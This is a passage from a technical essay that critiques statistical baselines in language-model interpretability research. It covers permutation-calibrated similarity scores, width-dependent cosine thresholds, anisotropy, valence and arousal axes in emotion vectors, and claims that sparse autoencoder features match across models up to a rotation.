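The calibration in the last column uses permutations. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each picture meets the wrong caption, and recompute the score 200 to 500 times. Width, sample size and the shape of each set of states stay the same, and only the pairing changes. They take the value τ that 95 per cent of the scores don't exceed and compute

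calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ))

where s is the original score. A perfect match remains at 1, and anything at or below τ becomes 0. (The table uses the average chance level in place of τ, which is nearly the same when shuffled scores vary little.) Permutation is safer than the formula because real hidden states vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which makes the true chance level lower than d/(n + d).

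Depth also inflates similarity scores when only the highest is reported. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. For models with 32 and 24 layers, that is the best of 768 comparisons, much like the best of 320 probes. The remedy is also the same, and each shuffle applies one reordering of the inputs to all layers. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still produced inflated scores for simulated models with nothing in common.

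### Which claims of convergence survive

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of language and vision models. The width ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. The table shows the correlation between the language model's ability and its similarity to the vision models:

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
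|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (10 per input) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (100 per input) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The nearest-neighbour score is the share of an input's k closest neighbours in one model that are also among its k closest in the other. For unrelated models, it averages k/(n − 1) at any width, where n is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours, this is about 0.01. Calibration therefore changes the score very little, and the trend remains.

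They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, but they found little evidence that the overall geometry converges. A version of CKA that responds only to small distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seem to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are.

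The similarity was significant (p < 0.05) for all 204 pairs under every kind of score that was tested for significance, including CKA. The claim that overall similarity grows with ability has weaker support, but the evidence against it is not conclusive, because the 204 pairs include only 12 language models. If these are the independent units, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so a modest global trend remains possible.

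Grouping by topic is also a fairly ordinary explanation for the surviving result. If both models group inputs by topic, such as birds or bridges, they will share many neighbours, and better models will do this more reliably. Shuffling all the inputs removes this agreement along with any other. Shuffling captions only within a topic would test whether the models share any finer structure. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles of this kind when inputs come in groups, because an unrestricted shuffle is not a valid test in that case.

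### "Near-orthogonal" in standard deviations

A fixed cosine threshold also ignores the model's width. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) tracked difference-of-means vectors for 17 concepts across the layers of 29 models. For each concept and model, Henry compared the vector's direction at the start and end of the range of layers where the concept takes shape. The absolute cosine averaged 0.285, and in 15.4 per cent of the 493 cases it was below 0.1, which Henry calls near-orthogonal.

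Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, uses the same term for an angle. The prediction direction is the output vector of the token the model is about to predict. Guda measured the angle between this direction and the principal components of the hidden states in ten instruction-tuned models. Averaged over layers and models, the angle was 83.8, 86.7 and 85.8 degrees on three sets of prompts.

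The cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d. The table divides Henry's threshold and the cosines of Guda's three angles (0.108, 0.058 and 0.073) by this figure. The models in Guda's study have widths from 2,880 to 8,192, and 512 is the width of the smallest Pythia model:

| Width | 1/√d | Cosine of 0.1 | 86.7° | 85.8° | 83.8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.044 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
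| 2,880 | 0.019 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 9.8 |

At a width of 512, about 2 per cent of random pairs have an absolute cosine above 0.1. At 4,096, practically none do. Two directions with a cosine of 0.09 at that width fall under Henry's threshold, even though they are almost six standard deviations from chance. The pairs counted as near-orthogonal therefore include both unrelated pairs and weakly but reliably related ones. In real models the distances from chance are smaller, by about half in the Llama measurements of Patrawala and colleagues.

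Henry's main claim, that the directions turn a long way, is sound. A cosine of 0.285 is an angle of 73 degrees, while estimation error alone would give a cosine of about 0.97. But at a width of 4,096, 0.285 is 18 standard deviations above the zero expected for random directions, so the final direction typically retains a good deal of the first.

It is harder to defend Guda's interpretation that models keep most of their variation away from the prediction direction so that the variation doesn't interfere with the choice of the next token. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions makes an average angle of 89.3 degrees with any given axis. If the measured angles are with single axes, the prediction direction is closer to the main components than a random direction would be on average. At the last layer the angle falls to about 73 degrees on one set of prompts, which is even further from chance.

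The chance level is different when the angle is measured to the whole space spanned by several components. For k components, the typical cosine is √(k/d), which gives 87.2 degrees for ten components and a width of 4,096. An average of 86.7 degrees would then be close to chance, and 83.8 degrees would correspond to about twice the chance cosine. Here too, the angles are not evidence that models avoid the prediction direction. A more direct test would divide the variance of the hidden states along the prediction direction by their average variance per dimension. A ratio well below 1 would support Guda's account.

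### When unrelated sentences have a cosine of 0.997

Anisotropy raises the baseline, so even a very high cosine may mean nothing. Jeong measured anisotropy as the mean cosine between the hidden states of 20 neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." and "Paris is the capital of France." In the base version of Gemma-3 1B, the mean was 0.997. Random directions in this model's 1,152 dimensions would have cosines near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.029.

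A large component common to all the states explains such a value. Suppose every state is m + x, where m is the same for all sentences, x differs from sentence to sentence, and all the x have equal length. If the x are unrelated to one another and perpendicular to m, then

mean cosine = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖x‖²)

For this to equal 0.997, x must account for only 0.3 per cent of the squared length. Two sentences with exactly opposite x would then still have a cosine of 0.994, so differences between sentences can only move the cosine between 0.994 and 1. A cosine of 0.995 would indicate a strong difference, although in another model it would suggest that the sentences were nearly identical. Subtracting m restores the full range from −1 to 1.

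The baseline also tends to be lower in larger models. Among Jeong's 12 models, anisotropy had a rank correlation of −0.88 with model size, with a low of 0.491 in Mistral 7B Instruct. A raw cosine of 0.8 between two states is therefore well above the average for unrelated sentences in Mistral but far below it in Gemma.

Jeong's main comparison uses centred emotion vectors, which have had their common component removed. For each model, Jeong made a table of the cosines between the 21 vectors, then correlated the tables across models. The tables for the instruction-tuned versions of five architectures other than Gemma correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.92. The base Gemma model's table correlated at only about 0.2 with every other model's, including that of its instruction-tuned version. Jeong takes this as a sign that extreme anisotropy makes the comparison unreliable, and notes that shifting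 and rescaling each table can't help because neither changes a correlation.

Anisotropy before centring doesn't by itself explain a poor result after centring. The cosines between Gemma's centred vectors vary more than those of any other model, with a standard deviation of 0.333. This would happen if one or two rogue dimensions dominated the vectors, because most pairs would then point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation before computing the cosines would test this explanation.

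Numerical precision is another possible cause. With the 16-bit numbers Jeong used, the base model's values became undefined from about layer 12 of 26 onwards. The search in the base model therefore could not have chosen layer 15, which also affects the claim that instruction tuning moved the best layer for emotions from 9 to 15.

### Random subspaces of equal size

A matched null gives the random comparison the same dimension as the thing being tested. Henry used one to test whether the concept directions matter. Removing a concept's direction from the hidden states reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3 per cent on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07 per cent. In every case, removing the concept direction reduced it more than removing any of the ten random ones. The first average is about 950 times the second, but this ratio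 depends on the model's width d. A random direction captures about 1/d of a vector's squared length, so the same effect in a model twice as wide would give twice the ratio, and Henry rightly doesn't treat it as a measure of strength.

The same approach works for subspaces. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a steering vector acts directly on the model's output. The researcher takes the output vectors of 100 relevant tokens and computes the share of the steering vector's squared length that lies in the subspace they span. For a random subspace of k dimensions, this share averages k/d, because each of the d perpendicular directions receives 1/d on average. A measured share of 0.05 then means opposite things in two models:

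| Width | Average share for random 100-dimensional subspaces | Standard deviation | Position of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | 0.087 | 0.012 | 3.1 below average |
| 4,096 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 7.5 above average |

In the narrower model, the steering vector is less similar to the output vectors than a random vector would be, while in the wider model it is about twice as similar as a random vector would be.

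Output vectors tend to share a common direction and differ systematically between frequent and rare words. Random subspaces match their dimension but not these properties, so a high share could come from either property rather than from the 100 tokens chosen. A stricter null would use the output vectors of 100 other tokens with similar frequencies. Abrahao's results suggest that controlling for frequency can make a large difference. Categories of frequent tokens had means closer to the overall average, with a mean correlation of −0.61 between a category's total frequency and its distance from that average. Shuffling tokens only among others of similar frequency still gave a correlation of −0.44, so about 70 per cent of the apparent effect of the categories came from word frequency.

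## Valence and arousal: testing named axes or the plane they span

A direction chosen to fit the data will fit to some degree by chance, and the expected chance fit rises with the number of directions the researcher could have chosen. This matters for the claim that language models organise emotions by valence and arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the first principal component of 171 emotion vectors in Claude correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second with ratings of arousal at 0.66.

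Numbers like these can support three different claims, in which PC1, PC2 and PC3 are the first three principal components:

- **Axes:** PC1 is valence and PC2 is arousal.
- **Plane:** an emotion's position in the plane of PC1 and PC2 predicts both ratings, whatever directions they take within it.
- **Subspace:** some larger set of components predicts both ratings.

The axis claim implies the other two, but the subspace claim can be true of a model even if none of its leading components is a valence or arousal axis.

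### One plane, two pairs of axes

Let x₁ and x₂ be an emotion's scores on PC1 and PC2, each rescaled to a variance of 1. If valence is a direction in this plane at an angle θ from PC1, then

valence = cos θ · x₁ + sin θ · x₂

The two scores are uncorrelated, so valence has a correlation of cos θ with PC1 and sin θ with PC2. A regression on both scores recovers it exactly at any angle:

| Angle from PC1 | Correlation with PC1 | Correlation with PC2 | Correlation with the best direction in the plane |
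|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the two components are rotated 45 degrees from the valence and arousal axes, each is an equal mixture of valence and arousal. A researcher who tests only the named axes will find that neither component aligns with either axis, even though the components span exactly the same plane.

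Psychologists have also argued about how to rotate these axes. James Russell's circumplex model of 1980 arranges emotions in a circle, with valence and arousal as its axes. In 1985, David Watson and Auke Tellegen favoured two other axes, positive affect (from sluggish to enthusiastic) and negative affect (from calm to distressed), which lie at about 45 degrees to Russell's. Valence is proportional to positive minus negative affect, and arousal to their sum. Both pairs of axes predict ratings equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as evidence that positive and negative affect have different causes.

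Principal components alone don't provide that evidence, because they depend on which emotion words are on the list. If valence and arousal vary equally across the list and have even a slight positive correlation, PC1 runs exactly halfway between them, close to Watson and Tellegen's positive affect. If the correlation is slightly negative, PC1 runs close to their other axis, negative affect.

### Correlations in six Gemma 2 models

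Hollowell first tested the axes in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, then extended the test to three sizes of Gemma 2, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The components come from all 171 emotions, and the correlations from the 45 that have human ratings:

| Model | Variance on PC1 (%) | Variance on PC2 (%) | Valence with PC1 | Arousal with PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6 | 12.8 | 0.711 | 0.499 |
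| 2B tuned | 31.9 | 12.7 | 0.764 | 0.363 |
| 9B base | 29.8 | 13.9 | 0.715 | 0.577 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2 | 13.6 | 0.777 | 0.554 |
| 27B base | 26.7 | 13.4 | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3 | 12.9 | 0.772 | 0.578 |

All twelve correlations were significant against a null distribution that Hollowell built by shuffling the ratings. This null is suitable because the components come from the vectors alone, with no rotation towards the ratings.

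The correlations between each component and the other rating show whether the axes are rotated within the plane. In 27B base, PC1 had a correlation of −0.13 with arousal and PC2 a correlation of −0.02 with valence. Hollowell concludes that the components are not "a rotated blend", and the arithmetic supports this. The best direction for valence lies about 2 degrees from PC1 and the best direction for arousal about 11 degrees from PC2. Rotating the axes would raise the correlation with arousal only from 0.67 to about 0.68. (This treats the two components as uncorrelated over the 45 rated emotions, which is only guaranteed over all 171.)

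Much of the arousal information missing from the plane is on PC3. A regression on PC2 and PC3 together predicted arousal with a correlation of 0.725 to 0.750 in all six models. In the base models, the correlation with PC2 alone rises by 0.17 from the smallest model to the largest, while the joint correlation rises by only about 0.02. Larger base models therefore represent arousal about as well as smaller ones across the two components, but more of it lies on PC2, so testing PC2 alone would exaggerate the improvement with size.

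### Why arousal moves between components

In 27B base, PC2 has 13.4 per cent of the variance and PC3 has 11.6 per cent. When two components are nearly tied, a small change in the data can rotate them a long way. If their variances are λ₂ and λ₃, and their scores have a covariance of c in a new set of emotions, the new components are rotated by

½ arctan(2c / (λ₂ − λ₃))

In a random sample of 45 emotions, the correlation between two unrelated components has a standard deviation of about 0.15. A correlation of that size would rotate PC2 and PC3 by about 32 degrees, but PC1 and PC2 by only about 12, because PC1 has twice the variance of PC2. Valence would keep 98 per cent of its correlation with PC1, while arousal could gain or lose a large part of its correlation with PC2.

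This agrees with Hollowell's result from refitting the components on the 45 rated emotions alone. Arousal moved from PC2 to PC3 in all six models but was at least as easy to find as before, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.77. The order of the components was also unstable. In 1,000 resamples of the 45 emotions, arousal was on PC2 in 25 to 36 per cent, depending on the model. Refitting on the 161 emotions in a larger set of ratings returned arousal to PC2 in five of the six models, but refitting on the 126 in a third set did so in only two.

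The direction that tracks arousal also changes between layers. With the sign convention held fixed, arousal's correlation with PC2 in the 27B base model was 0.44 at layer 16, −0.41 at layer 26 and 0.67 at layer 31. PC2 and PC3 together predicted arousal with a correlation of 0.71 at layer 26, 0.75 at layer 31 and 0.81 at layer 40. The main change between layers 26 and 31 is therefore in how arousal is split between the two components, although a test of PC2 alone at layer 26 would suggest that the model represents arousal in reverse.

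Hollowell required each axis to remain stable across layers and across sets of emotions of different sizes. Valence met this requirement but arousal did not, so Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated, despite a correlation almost identical to Claude's. That conclusion is sound for the claim that PC2 is arousal, but it doesn't settle whether the model represents arousal, because the joint correlation, which doesn't depend on how PC2 and PC3 are rotated, is fairly steady from layer 26 onwards. Sofroniew and colleagues had already noted that arousal in Claude is a mixture of the two components, depending on the layer.

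Cleaning the vectors can also reorder the components, because it deletes whole directions. Unlike a rotation, this changes lengths and angles and can't be undone. In 27B base at layer 31, cleaning removed 18 per cent of the variance but changed the correlations little. When Hollowell used input vectors alone, cleaning revealed the correlation between valence and PC1 in the four smaller models, but it lowered the correlation between arousal and PC2 in all six, from 0.19–0.33 to 0.12–0.18.

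Before cleaning, valence in the smaller models may have been on PC2 or PC3, so its near-zero correlation with PC1 doesn't mean it was missing. Regressing the ratings on the first several components, before and after cleaning, would show whether cleaning uncovers valence or only moves it to PC1.

### What registration fixed, and what it left open

In the study of six models, Hollowell labelled each analysis by when its plan was fixed. For a registered analysis, the measure, predicted direction and any minimum effect size were in a document locked on 20 July 2026. By then Hollowell knew the results for 27B base but had not extracted vectors from the other five models. A pre-stated analysis had a plan fixed after the registered work but before the analysis ran. All other analyses were unregistered. Hollowell settled some details, including which comparisons belonged to each group of tests, only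 on 25 July, when values for every model were already available, and therefore counts those choices as pre-stated.

For a change in correlation, the minimum effect was 0.15. These are the main registered predictions about the axes:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| PC1's share of variance rises with model size | Fell by 4.9 points (base) and 4.6 points (tuned) |
| Valence correlation rises with size | Rose by 0.01 in both |
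| Arousal correlation rises with size | Rose by 0.17 (base) and 0.22 (tuned), p = 0.24 and 0.20 |
| Tuning raises the valence correlation | Rose by 0.06, below the minimum |
| Tuning raises the arousal correlation | Fell by 0.08, below the minimum |
| Arousal leaves PC2 when the components come from 45 emotions | Left PC2 in all six models |
| Tuned models keep arousal on PC2 more often than base models | No model of either kind did |

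The first result is the most useful because the drop was about 39 standard errors in the opposite direction from the registered prediction. Without that prediction, an author could easily have presented the drop as expected, since larger models have more dimensions over which to spread the variance.

The third row shows that registration doesn't guarantee a good test. The registered test treated the correlations in different models as independent, although they all use the same 45 emotions. When Hollowell resampled those emotions jointly across models, the standard errors were about a quarter as large and the p value for the base models was about 0.00001. Because this analysis was unregistered, Hollowell still calls the rise a lead, not a finding.

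The registration set the readout two thirds of the way through the model. This came to layer 17.33 in the 2B models, so it named layer 17 for the main analysis and layer 18 as a check. In 2B base, the arousal correlation was 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18. Using layer 18 cut the rise in the base models from 0.17 to 0.01, and the rise in the tuned models from 0.22 to 0.12. If PC2 and PC3 together predict arousal equally well at both layers, a rotation of about 21 degrees between them would be enough to produce the jump between layers.

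Another registered prediction was that the valence axis would match well across models and the arousal axis less well. Hollowell did not report this comparison, because the analysis aligned the two axes jointly, using a Procrustes fit of each emotion's position on PC1 and PC2. Across nine pairs of models, the best fit rotated the axes by at most 2.2 degrees and left a disparity of 0.005 to 0.049, where 0 is a perfect match. Hollowell concludes that the models differ in the positions of individual emotions, not in the orientation of the axes.

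That conclusion is too strong, because the fit can rotate positions only within the plane. If PC2 tilts towards PC3, the plane itself changes, and this appears as disparity instead of rotation. Assuming that disparity is a share of the total squared length, as is usual, a value of 0.049 could come from PC2 tilting by about 22 degrees while PC1 stays fixed. The arousal correlations suggest a tilt of about that size, since within the plane of PC2 and PC3, arousal lies about 46 degrees from PC2 in 2B base and about 26 degrees in 27B base.

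### Rotating first and testing afterwards

A researcher who doesn't want to fix the axes in advance can rotate them to fit the ratings, provided that they also fit a rotation when computing the null. Psychologists learned the need for this from factor analysis, where a Procrustes rotation turns the factors towards a pattern that a theory predicts. In 1967 John Horn applied such rotations to random data and obtained factors that seemed to support the theory.

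Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, addressed the problem with a permutation test. They trained a classifier on the hidden states to distinguish each pair of emotions, and used its accuracy as the distance between them. From these distances they drew a two-dimensional map of the emotions at each layer. They then used a Procrustes fit with one rescaling to bring the map as close as possible to human ratings of valence and arousal for 17 emotions. Their score is R², the share of variance in the ratings that the fitted map explains.

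They then shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times and repeated the whole fit after each shuffle. Each shuffled map therefore got its own best rotation, so the chance level includes the improvement in fit that rotation allows. That improvement is considerable even for unrelated maps. When I compared such maps without using the models, with 17 points spread equally in both dimensions, R² averaged at most about 0.03 with fixed axes and about 0.09 with free rotation and reflection.

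The shuffled fits correct for this, whereas a comparison with fixed-axis chance would not.

The alignment was significant in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral 7B and 34 of 80 layers of Llama 3 70B Instruct. At the 5 per cent level, chance alone would give about two, two and four significant layers, respectively. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the tests are far from independent, but the Gemma result in particular is hard to attribute to chance.

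The test only partly supports the plane claim, because valence alone can make the result significant. Under the same assumptions as before, the 5 per cent threshold is an R² of about 0.23. A map that matched valence perfectly but arousal not at all would score about 0.25, or more if valence dominated the map. To test arousal separately, Choi and Weber could shuffle the arousal ratings only among emotions of similar valence and refit each time. This would need a longer list of emotions, because 17 allow few such shuffles.

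The test also cannot show that valence and arousal are the right names for the axes. Replacing them with positive and negative affect would rotate the target by 45 degrees, but the fitted map would rotate with it and R² would stay the same.

### What a larger subspace costs

The chance level for the subspace claim depends on the number of components. Once centred, the ratings of 45 emotions form a vector in a space of 44 dimensions. A regression on k unrelated components finds the part of that vector lying in a random k-dimensional subspace, which contains k/44 of its squared length on average. The expected R² is therefore k/44, and for 27 emotions it is k/26. The table gives the square roots, which are on the same scale as a correlation:

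| Unrelated components in the regression | 45 emotions | 27 emotions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

A correlation of 0.67 with arousal is strong evidence when it comes from PC2 alone, as in 27B base, but no evidence when it comes from an ordinary regression on 20 components, which can fit that well by chance. Testing a plane inflates the correlation much less, since adjusting the joint correlation of 0.75 for its two predictors lowers it only to about 0.73. Picking the best single component out of ten also inflates it fairly little, with a chance level of about 0.28.

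Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, make the subspace claim about arousal. They built vectors for 27 emotions from labelled online comments. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first principal component alone reached a correlation of 0.89 with valence, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. Fitting a ridge regression, which penalises large weights, on several components at once raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

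These figures measure how well the axes fit the same 27 ratings used to set their weights, so 0.87 has to be compared with a chance level that depends on the number of components and the penalty. Fitting the regression on some emotions and predicting the others would avoid this problem. Hollowell reached 0.89 for arousal with a regression on several components in Gemma and takes this as agreement with Sun and colleagues. The agreement is weak evidence, since two flexible regressions can produce similar values partly by chance.

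Hollowell's other explanation for the difference between the studies, that one used a shorter list of emotions, is more convincing. With random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal also no longer lined up with PC2 in two out of three cases in Gemma, and its median correlation with PC2 fell to 0.43. The two models may therefore represent arousal in much the same way, and the shorter list may make it harder to find on one component.

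Sun and colleagues also applied their axes to 44,728 English words with human ratings. The correlation at the best layer was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the weak arousal result to the lack of context, since a single word gives little indication of how activated someone is, and earlier studies found the same difference. Overfitting to 27 emotions would also lower the arousal correlation. They report that both correlations are significant at p < 10⁻¹⁶, but with so many words, a correlation of 0.04 would also meet that threshold.

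The arousal axis is also less well determined than the valence axis. When Sun and colleagues replaced the model's own ratings of the 27 emotions with human ones, the old and new valence axes had a cosine above 0.90 at every layer. For arousal, they report only that the cosine was above 0.65, which allows an angle of up to 49 degrees. A cosine of 0.65 would be far above chance in the full space of 4,096 dimensions, but within a subspace of ten components it is only about two standard deviations from zero, because the cosine between random directions there has a standard deviation of 0.32.

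The procedure makes the valence and arousal axes perpendicular, so the right angle between them is not evidence that the model represents valence and arousal as independent. The circle that the emotions form on these axes is only slightly more informative, because the axes reproduce the ratings with correlations of 0.97 and 0.87. If the ratings form a circle, the projected vectors will too.

### When arousal depends on the strength of valence

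All three claims depend on each rating increasing steadily along some direction, which may not hold for arousal. People tend to rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions as more activated than neutral ones, so arousal plotted against valence forms a V. If four emotions have valences of −2, −1, 1 and 2 and arousals of 2, 1, 1 and 2, the correlation is zero even though valence completely determines arousal, and rotating the valence axis would not reveal the relationship.

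Choi and Weber found such a V in their maps. When they reduced the emotions to one dimension, a nonlinear method preserved each emotion's neighbours better than a linear one. In two or more dimensions the two methods performed about equally well, so a flat plane is a reasonable description even if the emotions lie along a bent line within it.

Steering gave similar results. Sun and colleagues added their axes to a model's hidden states as it wrote, and had another model rate the text's valence and arousal from 1 to 5. At full strength, steering towards positive valence raised valence by 0.75 and arousal by 0.49. Steering towards negative valence lowered valence by 0.73 but still raised arousal, by 0.22. If the valence axis were merely tilted towards arousal, reversing it would have lowered arousal. Steering towards high arousal raised arousal by 0.50 with almost no effect on valence, so the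 arousal axis has an effect that the valence axis doesn't. Steering towards low arousal lowered arousal by only 0.16.

Hollowell reports that in 27B base, the correlation between an emotion's distance from the middle of PC1 and its position on PC2 was 0.24. The strength of valence would then account for only about 6 per cent of the variance on PC2. Adding the strength of valence to the regression as a separate predictor would show how much of the correlation between PC2 and arousal remains after accounting for the V shape.

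## Matching features across models after fitting a rotation

Hollowell's Procrustes fits could rotate emotions only within a plane. Researchers comparing two whole models may rotate the full space of hidden states, which gives the fit far more freedom. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that transformers trained from different seeds (random starting weights) learn the same features but represent them along axes related by a random rotation.

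The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. The encoder decides how strongly each learned feature fires on a hidden state h, and the decoder rebuilds the state by adding up the features' directions:

z_i = max(0, e_i·h + b_i)

ĥ = c + Σ z_i d_i

Here e_i is the encoder direction of feature i, d_i is its decoder direction, and b_i and c are constants. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping most z_i at zero. The reconstruction is usually scored by explained variance, which works like R² and is negative when the reconstruction is worse than guessing the mean state.

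To test whether two models share features, researchers commonly train an autoencoder on each and look for pairs of decoder directions with high cosine similarity. McCann counts a pair as a match if its similarity is above 0.5. By that rule, at least 98 per cent of features matched in the later layers of a small transformer, and at least 99 per cent in the intermediate layers of Pythia-70m.

### Four criteria, and what a rotation can explain

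The small transformer has 104,448 parameters, two layers and 64 dimensions. It takes sequences of three kinds of bracket and outputs each bracket's type, how many brackets are open, and whether the sequence is valid so far. In the main set of five networks, four copy their input and output weights from the fifth (seed 0) and keep them frozen during training. The larger test uses nine public Pythia-70m models, which have six layers and 512 dimensions and share no weights.

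In a forum post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says that the thresholds for four criteria were in place before any results were. They apply only to the small transformer:

| Criterion | Threshold | Seed 0 alone | Other seeds against seed 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: divergence between output probabilities | below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002–0.00019 |
| Weights: largest mean squared difference after alignment | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26–0.30 |
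| Causes: correlation of predicted and measured patching effects | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Prediction: correlation of predicted and measured ablation losses | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52–0.69 |

Patching replaces one component's output with another value, and ablation removes its contribution. McCann concedes that the last three results for seed 0 are automatic, because they compare the network with itself. Across seeds, the last two criteria use the same measurement, so they amount to one test. Three of the four pairs passed on behaviour, but all four failed on every other criterion.

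The rotation McCann proposed to explain these failures doesn't explain them well. The comparison of weights already included a search for the best rotation of the hidden states and the best reordering of attention heads and neurons, and the result still missed the threshold by a factor of more than 250. The ablation losses don't depend on the axes. If removing a head raises the loss by 2 in one network, it raises the loss by 2 in a rotated copy. The ablation losses of two networks that differed only by a rotation would therefore have a correlation of 1 if the heads were matched correctly.

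### Reconstruction before and after the rotation

The rotation does explain a different failure, which McCann found by applying one model's autoencoder to another model's hidden states. The reconstruction was usually worse than guessing the mean. McCann then recorded both models' states on the same text, as matrices A₀ and A₁ with one row per token, and found the rotation R that minimises ‖A₁R − A₀‖. The singular value decomposition A₁ᵀA₀ = UΣVᵀ splits the product into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. Leaving out the stretch gives the solution, R = UVᵀ.

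| | Small transformer, shared weights | Small transformer, independent | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance before rotation | negative | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976–0.990 | 0.965–0.987 | 0.85–0.99 |
| Correlation of firing before rotation | 0.03–0.51 | not reported | 0.01–0.08 |
| Correlation of firing after rotation | 0.27–0.74 | not reported | 0.25–0.44 |

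The ranges cover different positions in the network, but only those after the input for the shared-weight networks. The firing correlation compares how strongly a feature fires on each token in the two models.

If two models have the same features, an autoencoder trained on one should work directly on the other, and the first row of the table shows that it does not. The weaker claim, that the features match up to a fitted rotation, allows 130,816 adjustable parameters for each pair of Pythia models at each position, since a rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2. McCann adopted the weaker claim after the criteria failed, so it needs to be tested on data not used to fit the rotation.

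According to the forum post, a pair of large models would refute its claim if reconstruction were no better after the rotation than before. This test is too easy to pass, because when the starting score is −2, almost any adjustment that moves the second model's states towards the first's will improve the score.

### What random noise scores

High explained variance after the rotation is also weaker evidence than it looks. As a baseline for the small transformer, McCann gave the autoencoder random points with the same mean and covariance as real states, and it reconstructed them with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. McCann uses this baseline to show how poorly the autoencoder reconstructs the unrotated states, but it also means that inputs with no features can score almost as high as the rotated states.

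A rotation can give good reconstruction without matching features, because the autoencoder mainly has to reproduce the directions with the most variance. If both models' states form a long, thin cloud, turning one cloud to lie along the other is enough, even if the states at one end are about sport in one model and about law in the other. A useful control would fit the rotation by matching the two models' principal components in order of variance, without using information about which token each state came from. If that rotation also scored 0.95, the recovery would be little evidence that the models share features.

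Subtracting the mean may also account for part of the recovery. McCann centred both sets of states before fitting the rotation, and a difference between two models' means can ruin a reconstruction by itself. Centring the states without rotating them would separate the two effects.

Even within one model, good reconstruction doesn't determine the individual features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the argument for a linear autoencoder whose decoder directions, the columns of W, are perpendicular. If Q is any rotation of the features, the new decoder WQ reconstructs every input exactly as before, because WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ. The rotation may spread a signal from one feature over many, so a probe that uses only a few features can't adjust to it, although a probe that uses all of them can.

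The firing correlations are better evidence because they compare how features fire on the same tokens. They rise at both scales, so the rotated states share token-by-token information with the other model. But in Pythia, only 15 to 51 per cent of features, depending on the position, have a correlation above 0.5 after the rotation. By that standard, about half of the features do not match up to a rotation even at the best position.

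### Decoder directions that match too well

The 98 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. If the features of one Pythia model were randomly rotated copies of another's, a feature's cosine with its own copy would average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.044. Its best match among 4,096 unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.16. McCann found an average best-match cosine of 0.91 to 0.93.

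It would also be surprising if autoencoders trained on different models agreed better than autoencoders trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that autoencoders trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, with the same data but different seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their features. The comparison is loose, because those autoencoders had 131,000 features. EleutherAI also cites work suggesting that the kind of autoencoder McCann used, with a ReLU and a penalty on total firing, is more stable across seeds.

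The directions could match because every autoencoder started with the same random decoder and changed little in training. They would then agree whatever the models had learned. McCann doesn't state how the autoencoders were initialised. The Pythia autoencoders were trained on 65,536 tokens, or 16 per feature, so their decoders may well have stayed close to where they started. Even a partly random decoder with eight times as many directions as dimensions can reconstruct many different states if the encoder learns to use it. Training each autoencoder from a different starting point would test this explanation.

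Stricter matching rules would help as well. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) requires a cosine of at least 0.7, which McCann's average match would also pass. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) matches features once by encoder and once by decoder, and counts only the pairs found both times. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests also reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the model's output, which is closer to what "the same feature" ought to mean.

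### How a rotation can align unrelated vectors

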